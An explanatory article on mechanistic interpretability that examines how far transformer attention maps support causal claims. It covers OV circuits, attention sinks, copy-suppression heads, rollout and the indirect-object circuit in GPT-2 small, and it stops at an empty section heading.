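# Attention maps as causal evidence: what they show about how a transformer works, and what they do not

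## What an attention map is and what a causal claim requires

An attention map is a table of numbers from inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. For one input and one attention head, a small unit of the network, the table gives the weight that head put on each position of the input when computing its output at each position. Researchers usually draw the table as a heatmap.

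People have read attention maps as explanations since the transformer first appeared. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the architecture, remarked that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed maps whose patterns seemed to follow the structure of the sentence. Visualisation work multiplied in the next few years, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute that came with it over whether attention is enough to explain what happens inside a model. That dispute is still open, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the status of attention weights as mechanistic evidence as contested. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) points out that early work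 seldom stated its underlying assumption that if a head attends strongly to a word, the word must matter to the output. Testing that assumption requires knowing what the numbers in the map are and what "matter" means.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position predicts the next token. Each position starts with a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its place in the text. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, but it carries information between layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into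 one score for every token in the vocabulary. A final step turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

Each layer contains a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on every position separately, and several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretability in the Wild* that only the heads do this. So when a model finishes a sentence with a name from ten words back, some head or chain of heads must have brought information about that name forward.

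The heads of a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. This is harder to see in the original description of the transformer, which joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are mathematically the same. The additive version is useful here because it makes clear what it means to remove one head and leave the others in place.

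### The attention formula, and how to read a row

From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position i should draw on position j, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides by the square root of d, the length of those vectors, because long vectors otherwise produce very large products (with 64 entries, the size Vaswani and colleagues used, the divisor is 8). A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

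Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The sum runs over all positions m up to and including i, because a language model masks later positions so that a prediction cannot use words that have not come yet. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights in a row sum to 1, and adding the same amount to every score in the row leaves the weights unchanged. A weight therefore shows how a position scored relative to the others in its row, but not whether any of them was a good match.

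The attention map is the table of all the Aᵢⱼ. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one row of the map belongs to the final "to". For a few heads in GPT-2 small, the model Wang and colleagues studied, the cell under "Mary" in that row averages about 0.59 over many sentences of this form. The other thirteen tokens, including the comma and the final "to", share the remaining 0.41. Read literally, the row means that the value vector at "Mary" received about 59 per cent of the weight in the head's average at "to".

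What the head then writes into the residual stream at position i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (OV xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j (after a normalisation step) and OV is a matrix, the product of the one that makes values and the one that maps them back to full size. Elhage and colleagues call this part of the head's weights the output-value (OV) circuit, and the part that produces the Aᵢⱼ the query-key (QK) circuit. The two are separable. Where a head attends is one question, and what it writes once it attends there is another. They suggest a thought experiment: run the model once and record every attention map, then run it again with the maps frozen at the recorded values. In a model built only of attention layers, the logits in the second run are a plain linear function of the input tokens, and everything that remains to be explained lies in the OV circuits. A map displays the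 result of the QK circuit in full. Of the OV circuit it displays nothing.

### A test sentence and a unit of measurement

The sentence about Mary and John comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task used in many later experiments. The right continuation is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and tested GPT-2 small on them. GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. It is tiny by current standards, but its 144 heads are few enough for a researcher to test each one.

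They scored the model mainly by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples the mean difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of the right name was only 49 per cent, because continuations other than the two names received most of the remaining probability.

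There are good reasons to prefer the logit difference to the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that it suits the way a transformer works. The final residual stream is a sum, so whatever a component adds to it shifts the logit difference by a definite amount, apart from the effect of a final normalisation. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Subtracting John's logit also removes the influence of components that raise the logits of names in general. The logit difference also detects components that make the right answer less likely, which is one reason *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it.

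### What it means for a head to cause an output

The claim that a head causes the answer "Mary" is a claim about what would happen if the head did something else. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort the possible evidence using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, where A goes along with B. The second is intervention, where changing A changes B. The third is the counterfactual, where B would have been different in this particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. For example, if the activity in some layer predicts that a model will refuse a request, the layer may produce the refusal, or something earlier may cause both the activity and the refusal.

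An intervention on a network overwrites one component's activity with a chosen value, leaves the input and weights unchanged, and lets the rest of the computation run. Epidemiologists often have to rely on observed associations, but a researcher with a model's weights does not. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that the whole causal graph is known down to the individual parameter, and that the researcher can read or change any part of it. Joshi and colleagues nonetheless regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable. That seems too strong for a narrow claim such as "with this head set to zero, the model would have answered John to this sentence", which a single rerun settles, but it is a fair warning about broader claims, such as what concept a head represents.

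Most causal tests use ablation or activation patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on an unrelated input. Activation patching runs the model on one input while replacing a component's activity with its value from a chosen contrasting input, such as the same sentence with different names.

Researchers can use these tools to test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour (the behaviour breaks without it) or sufficient (restoring it alone, in a run where the behaviour has broken, brings the behaviour back). Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither implies the other. If a behaviour requires two components, A and B, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. If either is enough, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so a researcher who removes only A sees no change and may wrongly conclude that A does nothing.

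A second distinction concerns the route an effect takes through the model. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later component B reads A's output and adds 1 more in response. The rest of the model adds 0.5, so the intact model's logit difference is 3.5.

- Set A to zero and hold B at the value it had in the intact run. The score falls to 1.5. The drop of 2 is A's direct effect, what A itself adds to the output scores.
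- Set A to zero and let B recompute. B now finds nothing to respond to, and the score falls to 0.5. The drop of 3 is A's total effect.

The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect. If B instead writes −2 whenever A writes 2, A still has a direct effect of 2, but its total effect is zero because removing A also removes B's −2. McGrath and colleagues call this pattern erasure. They also describe self-repair, in which B adds nothing until A is removed and then replaces A's contribution, so the total effect is again zero.

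Only a component that writes at the last position can directly affect the prediction there. A head that writes at the second "John" can have a large total effect on the answer, but all of that effect passes through later heads that carry the information to the final "to".

A causal claim about a head, such as "this head causes the answer", is thus incomplete until the experimenter specifies what they replaced the head's activity with, which inputs they used, how they measured the output, and whether they held later components fixed or let them recompute.

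### Why a map looks like a diagram of information flow

An attention map records a single run in which nobody changed anything, so it is an observation, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. Reading more into it is understandable, because the weights are factors in the computation itself, unlike blood flow in a brain scan, which is a side effect of neural activity. Attention heads are also the only way information moves between positions. A line from "to" back to "Mary" shows that the head computed part of its output at "to" from the vector at "Mary".

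Attention maps can be taken at face value in very simple models. Elhage and colleagues found that the maps are straightforward to interpret where heads act in isolation, as in a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs. They become harder to interpret when one head's output feeds the queries, keys or values of another, as can happen across the twelve layers of GPT-2 small.

An attention map does not include the second run that a causal claim requires, in which something is changed. That run can change which inputs appear most important. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives an example from a transformer trained on a problem in number theory, where each input position holds a numbered coefficient. Across the layers, positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. Activation patching ranked position 31 first, although its attention weight was below 0.01 in the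 head that the comparison lists. Position 13 came second, and position 11 was not in the top ten. The maps correctly showed that prime-numbered positions matter, but not which ones mattered most.

### Four steps between the map and the output

A reader who infers a cause from a large attention weight must make assumptions about four further steps, any of which can fail.

1. **How much the head writes.** The contribution from a position is the weight multiplied by the vector that the OV circuit makes there. If that vector is close to zero, a weight of 0.9 moves almost nothing.
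2. **In which direction it writes.** The vector may raise the logit of "Mary", lower it, or leave both names where they were. GPT-2 small contains heads that attend to the right name and push its score down.
3. **What the attended position holds.** The label "Mary" on the axis of a heatmap names the token that entered at that position. By the middle of the network the residual stream there also contains whatever earlier layers have added, including information that other heads brought in from other words.
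4. **What later components do with the result.** They may amplify it, cancel it or ignore it. After a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small there is only one MLP, a normalisation and the final matrix, while the output of a head in the first layer still has eleven more layers of heads and MLPs ahead of it.

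## Why a large attention weight can move little, or push the wrong way

A head's output at position i is the sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) is short for OV xⱼ, the vector that the OV circuit makes at position j. Each term has the length

‖Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = Aᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

and an attention map gives only the first factor. Suppose a head can attend to three positions, A, B and C:

| Position | Attention weight | Length of the OV vector | Length of the contribution |
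|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

On a heatmap, A would be the only bright cell in the row. But B contributes more than seven times as much as A, and even C, which would barely show, contributes slightly more than A. The output depends on the directions of these contributions as well as their lengths. The vectors from B and C have a combined length of 0.70 if they point the same way, but only 0.50 if they point in opposite directions, because they partly cancel.

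### Measuring the vector along with the weight

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales, instead of reading the weight alone. They called this norm-based analysis, because a vector's norm is its length. They tested it with 992 sequences of Wikipedia text on BERT, a 2018 Google model that many researchers were then studying through its attention maps.

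For most tokens the correction was modest. Within a head, vector lengths typically varied by about 22 per cent of their mean. The important exception was the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that heads gave separators very large weights, but that changing those weights made no difference to BERT's predictions of masked words. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 at separators, so a large weight usually went with a short vector and their product was small. For ordinary tokens the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

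They found something similar for common words. The more frequent a word was in BERT's training data, the shorter its vector tended to be (the rank correlation between rarity and length was 0.75), while its attention weight hardly varied with frequency. BERT was therefore discounting common words through the length of their vectors, which a map of attention weights could not have shown.

Norm-based analysis accounts for the size of the vector a head writes. It does not show the vector's direction or whether anything later in the network responds to that direction, so a large contribution is still only a possible cause.

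### Attention sinks and the softmax constraint

BERT's separator is an early example of an attention sink, a position that receives large weights from many others while contributing little content. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token and appears on a heatmap as a bright stripe down the left edge. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that 77 per cent of heads in GPT-2 XL and 99 per cent in LLaMA3-8B gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. When they gave LLaMA3-8B random tokens instead of sentences, the figure was still 91 per cent, so the pattern can hardly depend on what the first word means.

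Larger models have stronger sinks, at least within one family. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter threshold of 0.8. The share of heads that passed it rose from 46 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 78 per cent in the 405-billion-parameter version.

The usual explanation begins with softmax, which makes every weight positive and each row of weights sum to 1. A head therefore cannot give every position a weight of zero, even when the input contains nothing that the head responds to. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces this explanation to Xiao and colleagues, who described sinks in 2023. In their account, a query without a good match puts its weight on the earliest tokens because every later position can see them. If the vector at the sink is short, the weight placed there has almost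 no effect.

Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start token, a marker at the beginning of the input. They compare the head to an if-else statement. The value vector at the apostrophe is the longest in the sequence, and the one at the start token is the shortest, so the bright stripe at the start token on the head's attention map marks the places where the head is switched off.

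Could a head stay silent in another way, with a long vector at the sink and other contributions that cancel it? Only if the sink is weak. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound. Let the sink s receive at least 1 − ε of the weight, let V be the length of the longest vector at any position, and let the head's output be no longer than δ. Then

‖f(xₛ)‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

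For example, if a sink receives 95 per cent of the weight, the longest value vector has length 4 and the output is no longer than 0.05, the value vector at the sink can be no longer than about 0.26, because the other positions have too little weight to cancel anything larger. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the value vectors at the first token were much shorter than the average elsewhere.

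### What produces a sink

GPT-2 small, the model used in the Mary and John experiments, has strong sinks too. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that heads in layers 4 to 11 gave the first position an average weight of 0.563. Attention maps for "When Mary and John went to the store" should therefore have a bright column at "When".

Their explanation has three parts. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to every query regardless of the token. The first layer's MLP turns the code for "position 1" into a vector with a few very large entries. The key matrices respond strongly to those entries, so the key at position 1 lines up with the query bias. Every query then scores position 1 highly, whatever the text is.

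They tested this by changing one part at a time:

- With the query bias set to zero, the average weight on the first position fell from 0.563 to 0.251.
- With the code for position 1 replaced by the code for position 2, it fell to 0.017.
- With the three relevant columns of the key matrices set to zero, it fell to 0.367, whereas zeroing three random columns had no effect.
- With the identity of the first token erased and its position code left in place, it stayed at 0.561.

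The last result is the most useful for reading maps, because it shows that the bright column hardly depended on the word under it. The mechanism does not carry over to other models. Many have no query bias, for instance, and still develop sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce the same pattern through different mechanisms.

One change to the architecture weakens attention sinks in several models. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate to each head, which multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current position, so the head can shut off its output directly. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and in one layer from 83 to 4 per cent, while the models' predictions improved slightly.

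Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, ran a control for this result by training 7-billion-parameter models with different gates and comparing the proportion of heads with a sink. Without a gate, 46.0 per cent of heads had one. A gate that took the same values on every input reduced this only to 42.2 per cent, but a gate that responded to the current input reduced it to 4.5 per cent, with no loss in prediction quality. This is good evidence that sinks serve as a makeshift way of switching heads off.

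Softmax is probably not the only cause of attention sinks. Gu and colleagues attribute sinks only "at least partially" to softmax, even though their models with up to one billion parameters developed no sinks when they replaced it with a function that scores each position separately. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating cut the weight on the sink by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but mostly left the sink where it was. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of a learnable sink, an extra slot that can absorb attention without belonging to any token. This slot became the main sink in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others.

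### Why a sink can still matter

A sink affects a head's output by taking weight that would otherwise go to other positions. In the example with positions A, B and C, A behaves like a sink. Setting A's vector to zero removes a contribution of only 0.08. Preventing the head from attending to A has a much larger effect. The weights must still sum to 1, so B's rises from 0.15 to 0.75 and C's from 0.05 to 0.25. Their contributions grow fivefold, from 0.60 and 0.10 to 3.0 and 0.5.

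Barbero and colleagues trained a small model in which the start token always came first, then ran it without that token. The sink disappeared, and the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. That is roughly the difference between guessing among 15 equally likely tokens and guessing among 1,900. The same change barely affected a model trained without a fixed start token, because whichever token came first served as the sink.

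A large effect from deleting the start token does not show what the sink does in any particular head, because the deletion alters every head at once and gives the model a kind of input it never saw in training. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the token's importance from that of the heads that attend to it. The token can be essential to the model as a whole while many of those heads are expendable.

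How much performance drops when sinks are removed also depends on where their attention weight goes. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that removing the sinks among the image tokens in four vision-language models shifted their weight to another sink in the text, and accuracy changed by at most three points. Diffusion language models, which fill in a text over repeated passes, also lose little performance when their sinks are masked, according to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*.

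Researchers disagree about what a model gains from sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information across positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions could become nearly alike. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the network without the start token. They also predicted that training on longer texts would produce stronger sinks. It did in their small models, which had almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens.

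Sun and colleagues got a different result. In their larger models, the proportion of heads with a sink stayed between 42 and 46 per cent for maximum lengths from 256 to 4,096 tokens. It fell to between 1 and 13 per cent when they trained only on predictions that had a long stretch of text before them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that sinks form to prevent over-mixing in long texts, because sinks should then have been most common in the models trained this way. Sun and colleagues think sinks help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction. Their experiment does not affect the finding in Gemma 7B that an existing sink limits how far a change spreads.

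### Sinks that carry information

Some sinks also add information that later layers could use. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, studied sinks at later positions in Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. One head in an early layer had two such sinks. The head added the same vector to all tokens that attended to the same sink. This acted as a kind of tag, and the tokens still clustered by tag in a much deeper layer.

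A constructed two-layer model illustrates how a tag might be useful. The model averages only the numbers after a separator. In the first layer, every number after the separator attends to it and receives a large tag, while the numbers before it receive none. In the second layer, the last position attends to the tagged numbers and averages them. The separator adds nothing to the average, and its column on the map looks like any other sink, but without it the second layer could not exclude the earlier numbers.

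The construction proves that a sink can do this job. The evidence that Phi-3 relies on tags is weaker. Clustering shows that the tags survive, but not that the model uses them. Compression methods that destroyed some of the model's sinks left it worse at learning from examples in the prompt. But compression also damages many other things, so losing the sinks may not have caused the decline.

Fesser and colleagues tested the difference between silent and informative sinks more directly in image models, where image patches can act as sinks. They sorted sinks by the length of the vector and by whether the head wrote nearly the same thing everywhere. Zeroing the vector at a silent sink changed little, although blocking attention to it was disruptive, as in the arithmetic above. Zeroing the vector at a "broadcast" sink, which sends a shared update to many positions, changed the result. Both kinds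 produce the same bright stripe in an attention map. It is still unclear how common broadcast sinks are in language models.

### Heads that attend to the right name and lower its score

A long vector can also point the wrong way. Let u(Mary) and u(John) be the directions that the model's final matrix uses to score the two names. Leaving aside the final normalisation, position j contributes directly to the logit difference, through one head, the amount

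Aᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ) · (u(Mary) − u(John))

The dot product of the vector and the name direction can be negative. Suppose two heads have identical attention maps, and both give "Mary" a weight of 0.6. If the dot product is 3 in one head and −3 in the other, the first adds 1.8 to the logit difference and the second subtracts 1.8.

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, that attend from the final "to" to the right name and raise its score. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) They called these name mover heads. They also found two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which attend to names but reduce the logit difference.

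For the name movers, attention weight is a fair measure of how strongly a head affects a name's score. Wang and colleagues compared the attention weight on a name with how far the head's output pointed in that name's direction, and found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. But the attention map alone could not have shown that these heads raised the name's score rather than lowering it.

They learned that from the OV circuit. They took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP, and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, which gives what the head would write if it put all its attention there. They converted the result into scores for the whole vocabulary and checked whether the original name was among the top five. It was more than 95 per cent of the time for each name mover, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign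 of the OV matrix and ran the same test. The name was then in the top five 98 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for an average head, so these heads lower a name's score just as reliably as name movers raise it.

### Copy suppression, step by step

Wang and colleagues guessed that training produces negative name movers, which work against the right answer, because they hedge the model's predictions and so reduce its loss when it is confidently wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has a more specific function. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

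1. **Prior prediction.** Earlier components predict a word that already appears in the text. Here they raise the score of "love", so the residual stream at "and" contains the direction for "love".
2. **Attention back.** Head 10.7 forms its query from that residual stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. **Suppression.** The OV circuit turns what it finds at "love" into a vector that lowers the score of "love". With its main rival pushed down, "war" becomes more probable.

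The head attends from "and" to "love" because the model is already predicting "love", and it then lowers that prediction. The attention map shows this as a bright cell linking the two words, which a reader might well mistake for the reason the model predicts "love". The same happens in the IOI sentences, where the name movers raise the prediction of "Mary" and the negative heads then attend to "Mary" and lower it.

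McDougall and colleagues checked the second and third steps in the weights. To test the attention step, they compared a query built from the prediction of one token with the keys for every token in the vocabulary. The predicted token's own key scored highest for 95.72 per cent of tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so the head might have been matching only similar vectors. The match was much weaker when they built the queries from input tokens instead of predictions, which counts against that explanation.

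For suppression, they calculated how attending to a given token would make the head change the score of every token in the vocabulary. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the attended token's own score was among the ten most strongly reduced, out of some 50,000. In web text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24 per cent of cases.

*Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head* tested how much of the head's behaviour this account explains. It first replaced the head's direct contribution with an average and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. It then restored only the parts that the theory describes, letting the head respond only to the 5 per cent of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and keeping only the part of each vector that lowered the attended token's own score.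 The predictions now shifted 23.1 per cent as much as before, so the paper credits copy suppression with 76.9 per cent of the head's effect.

That figure is high for a single mechanism across ordinary text, but it covers only the head's direct effect, which accounts for most of the head's effect on the model's loss, and it depends on using the average as the baseline. The paper also says that its account cannot predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly. The mechanism also affects the results of experiments, since it produces 39 per cent of the self-repair that follows the removal of the name movers in the IOI task.

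### Reading a head's function from its weights

The copy test works on heads whose function someone has already guessed. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) extended the idea to every head in a model. Its method, MAPS, multiplies each head's OV matrix by the model's input and output token matrices. The product is a table M, whose entry for tokens s and t estimates how much the head would raise the score of token t after attending to token s.

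To test whether a head performs some operation, they take a list of pairs that express it, such as France and Paris or Egypt and Cairo. They count how often the second member is among the highest-scoring tokens in the first member's row of M, and say that the head implements the operation if this happens for at least 15 per cent of the pairs. They run the same count on −M to find heads that suppress the second member. A head that promotes capitals and a head that suppresses them could both attend to "France" with a weight of 0.9, but the sign of the scores in M would distinguish them without running the model.

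The estimates match fairly well what heads do when the model runs. In Llama-3.1 8B, the score computed from a head's weights had a correlation of 0.95 with what the head promoted for copying names, and 0.85 for countries and capitals. Removing heads gave stronger evidence. When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads that MAPS had picked out for naming capitals, one model's accuracy on that task fell from 97 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on other tasks did not fall. Removing random heads left accuracy at naming capitals at 95 per cent.

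The method is less reliable when surrounding text changes what a head does. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 for a word on its own and only 0.36 in context. The table M assumes that the attended position holds information about only one token, which is often untrue by the middle of a network. It also leaves out the QK circuit, so a researcher still needs the attention map to see whether a head attends to "France" in a particular sentence.

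## Why the attended word may not be the information used

The columns of an attention map are labeled with the input words, but a head reads the residual stream at each position. In the first layer, the stream holds only the token and its position in the text. In later layers, it also holds what earlier layers have added, so the label still identifies the position but doesn't describe all the information there.

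### How much of a word remains at its own position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this in BERT. For 408 passages averaging 58 tokens, they calculated how strongly each vector inside the network responded to a small change in each input token, and expressed each token's influence as a share of the total. After the first layer, the token at a vector's own position had a median share of 30.6 per cent. This fell to 14.4 per cent by layer 6 and 10.7 per cent after the last layer, which was still well above an equal share of less than 2 per cent. But at 30 per cent of positions in the last two layers, some other token had more influence than the one that labels the position in an attention map.

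Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original token from a vector in the last layer, choosing among the tokens of the same passage, and it succeeded 93 per cent of the time. So a vector labelled "John" probably still contains information about "John", along with much else. Which part a head uses depends on its weights. A head in the version of BERT they tested compresses a vector of 768 numbers into a value of 64 numbers, and the attention map does not show what survives the compression.

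Late layers may need less of this mixture than they receive. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, trained models whose last third of layers made their value vectors from the original token alone. In those layers, the information a head takes from a position comes only from the word shown there on the attention map. In a 12-layer model, the prediction error fell slightly, from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte, and adding the context back brought no improvement. Reusing the first layer's values in every layer made predictions worse (0.872). The queries and keys still drew on the full residual stream throughout. The experiment shows that a model can learn to work this way, but not that GPT-2 or BERT does.

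Information can also reach its destination in several steps, so no single attention map shows the route. The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a small transformer that learned to look up one memory cell by its address. Flipping the bit in the addressed cell changed the output about 99.5 per cent of the time, and flipping any other cell changed it about 0.5 per cent of the time. Yet for most addresses, the last position's attention barely concentrated on the addressed cell, because the bit moved towards that position over several layers.

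### Attention rollout and attention flow

An obvious response is to combine the maps of all the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of doing so. Both treat the network as a graph, with a node for each position in each layer and a link for each attention weight. Both average the heads of a layer into one map A, and then allow for the part of the residual stream that passes through the layer unchanged:

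Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Here I is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The formula assumes that half of what a position holds after each attention step was there before the step.

Attention rollout multiplies the adjusted weights along each path through the graph and adds up the paths. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could pass between two nodes. The narrowest pipe limits each path.

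Take a model with two layers and part of the sentence about Mary and John. In the first layer, the second "John" gives 0.8 of its attention to the first "John" and 0.2 to itself, while the final "to" attends only to itself. In the second layer, "to" gives 0.6 to the second "John" and 0.4 to itself. The three measures for the final "to" are:

| Input position | Second-layer attention weight | Rollout | Flow |
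|---|---|---|---|
| First "John" | 0 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Second "John" | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Final "to" | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The second-layer map assigns the first "John" a weight of 0. Rollout assigns it 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, because some of that word's content had already moved to the second "John". Flow assigns both names 0.3, since either name alone could use the full capacity of the link they share. Flow values therefore need not sum to 1.

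Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that they had trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement was much smaller in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, when it classified the sentiment of film reviews. The correlations with a gradient-based measure of importance were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

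Both methods use only attention weights, so they omit the MLPs and the vectors that the OV circuits produce. Averaging across heads also hides which head attended to which word. Because attention weights are never negative, both methods count a head that lowers a name's score the same as one that raises it.

Another weakness of rollout is that it assumes an equal split between old and new content, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls unjustified. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured the split instead, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They divided the output of each attention step into a part from the position's own vector and a part from all the others, and compared their lengths. In BERT, the part from other positions averaged 18.8 per cent, whereas rollout's formula implies 48.6 per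 cent. The difference compounds with depth. After twelve layers, a position that keeps 51 per cent of its content at each step has about 0.03 per cent left, while one that keeps 81 per cent has about 8 per cent.

These figures seem to conflict with those of Brunner and colleagues, who found that a word's own share was already below a third after one layer. The results probably differ because the Brunner team added up the separate influences of all the other tokens, while Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the combined vector, in which separate influences can cancel. There is no single correct figure for how mixed a position is.

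Abnar and Zuidema developed their methods on models in which every position can attend to every other. They warned that both methods favour early tokens in models that mask later words, such as GPT-2. Attention sinks on the first token would add to this bias, because rollout carries the sink's weight forward from layer to layer. Researchers still use rollout but describe it more carefully. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that terms such as "information flow" refer to what the rollout calculation encodes, not to exactly how the model's internal vectors change.

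### Attending to one "John" and passing on the position of the other

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name mover heads attend from the final "to" to "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues traced this to four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small, which they called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. They used path patching, which replaces a component's activity only along chosen routes. The S-inhibition heads feed into the name movers' queries, and when Wang and colleagues replaced that input, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

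On an attention map, the S-inhibition heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They carry the name "John" to the end of the sentence, as a reader would expect from the map, and the name movers then avoid that name. But they also carry information about the position of the first "John", which has more influence on the answer.

To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences. Swapping the names in the opening clause ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") preserves the name signal but reverses the position signal. Using new names in the same places preserves the position and makes the name irrelevant. With the other combinations, they had six conditions and measured the mean logit difference in each:

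| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone made the model prefer "John", while reversing the name signal alone did not. The logit difference is approximately a sum in which the position signal adds or subtracts 2.31 and the name signal 0.99. The average error is 7 per cent of the original logit difference.

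The position signal reaches the second "John" through earlier heads. Two of them attend from there to the first "John", and two induction heads attend to the word after it. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences where the position differed. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as altering the S-inhibition heads directly. When the sentences had different names in the same positions, the reduction was less than 8 per cent as large. The signal seems to encode the distance between the two mentions, since outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.56 before and 3.57 after). How the model represents this distance is still unknown.

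Rollout would correctly assign some credit to the first "John" here, because information did travel from there. Rollout could not show that this information was a location, or that it made other heads attend less to the word.

### From "Ivory" to "a"

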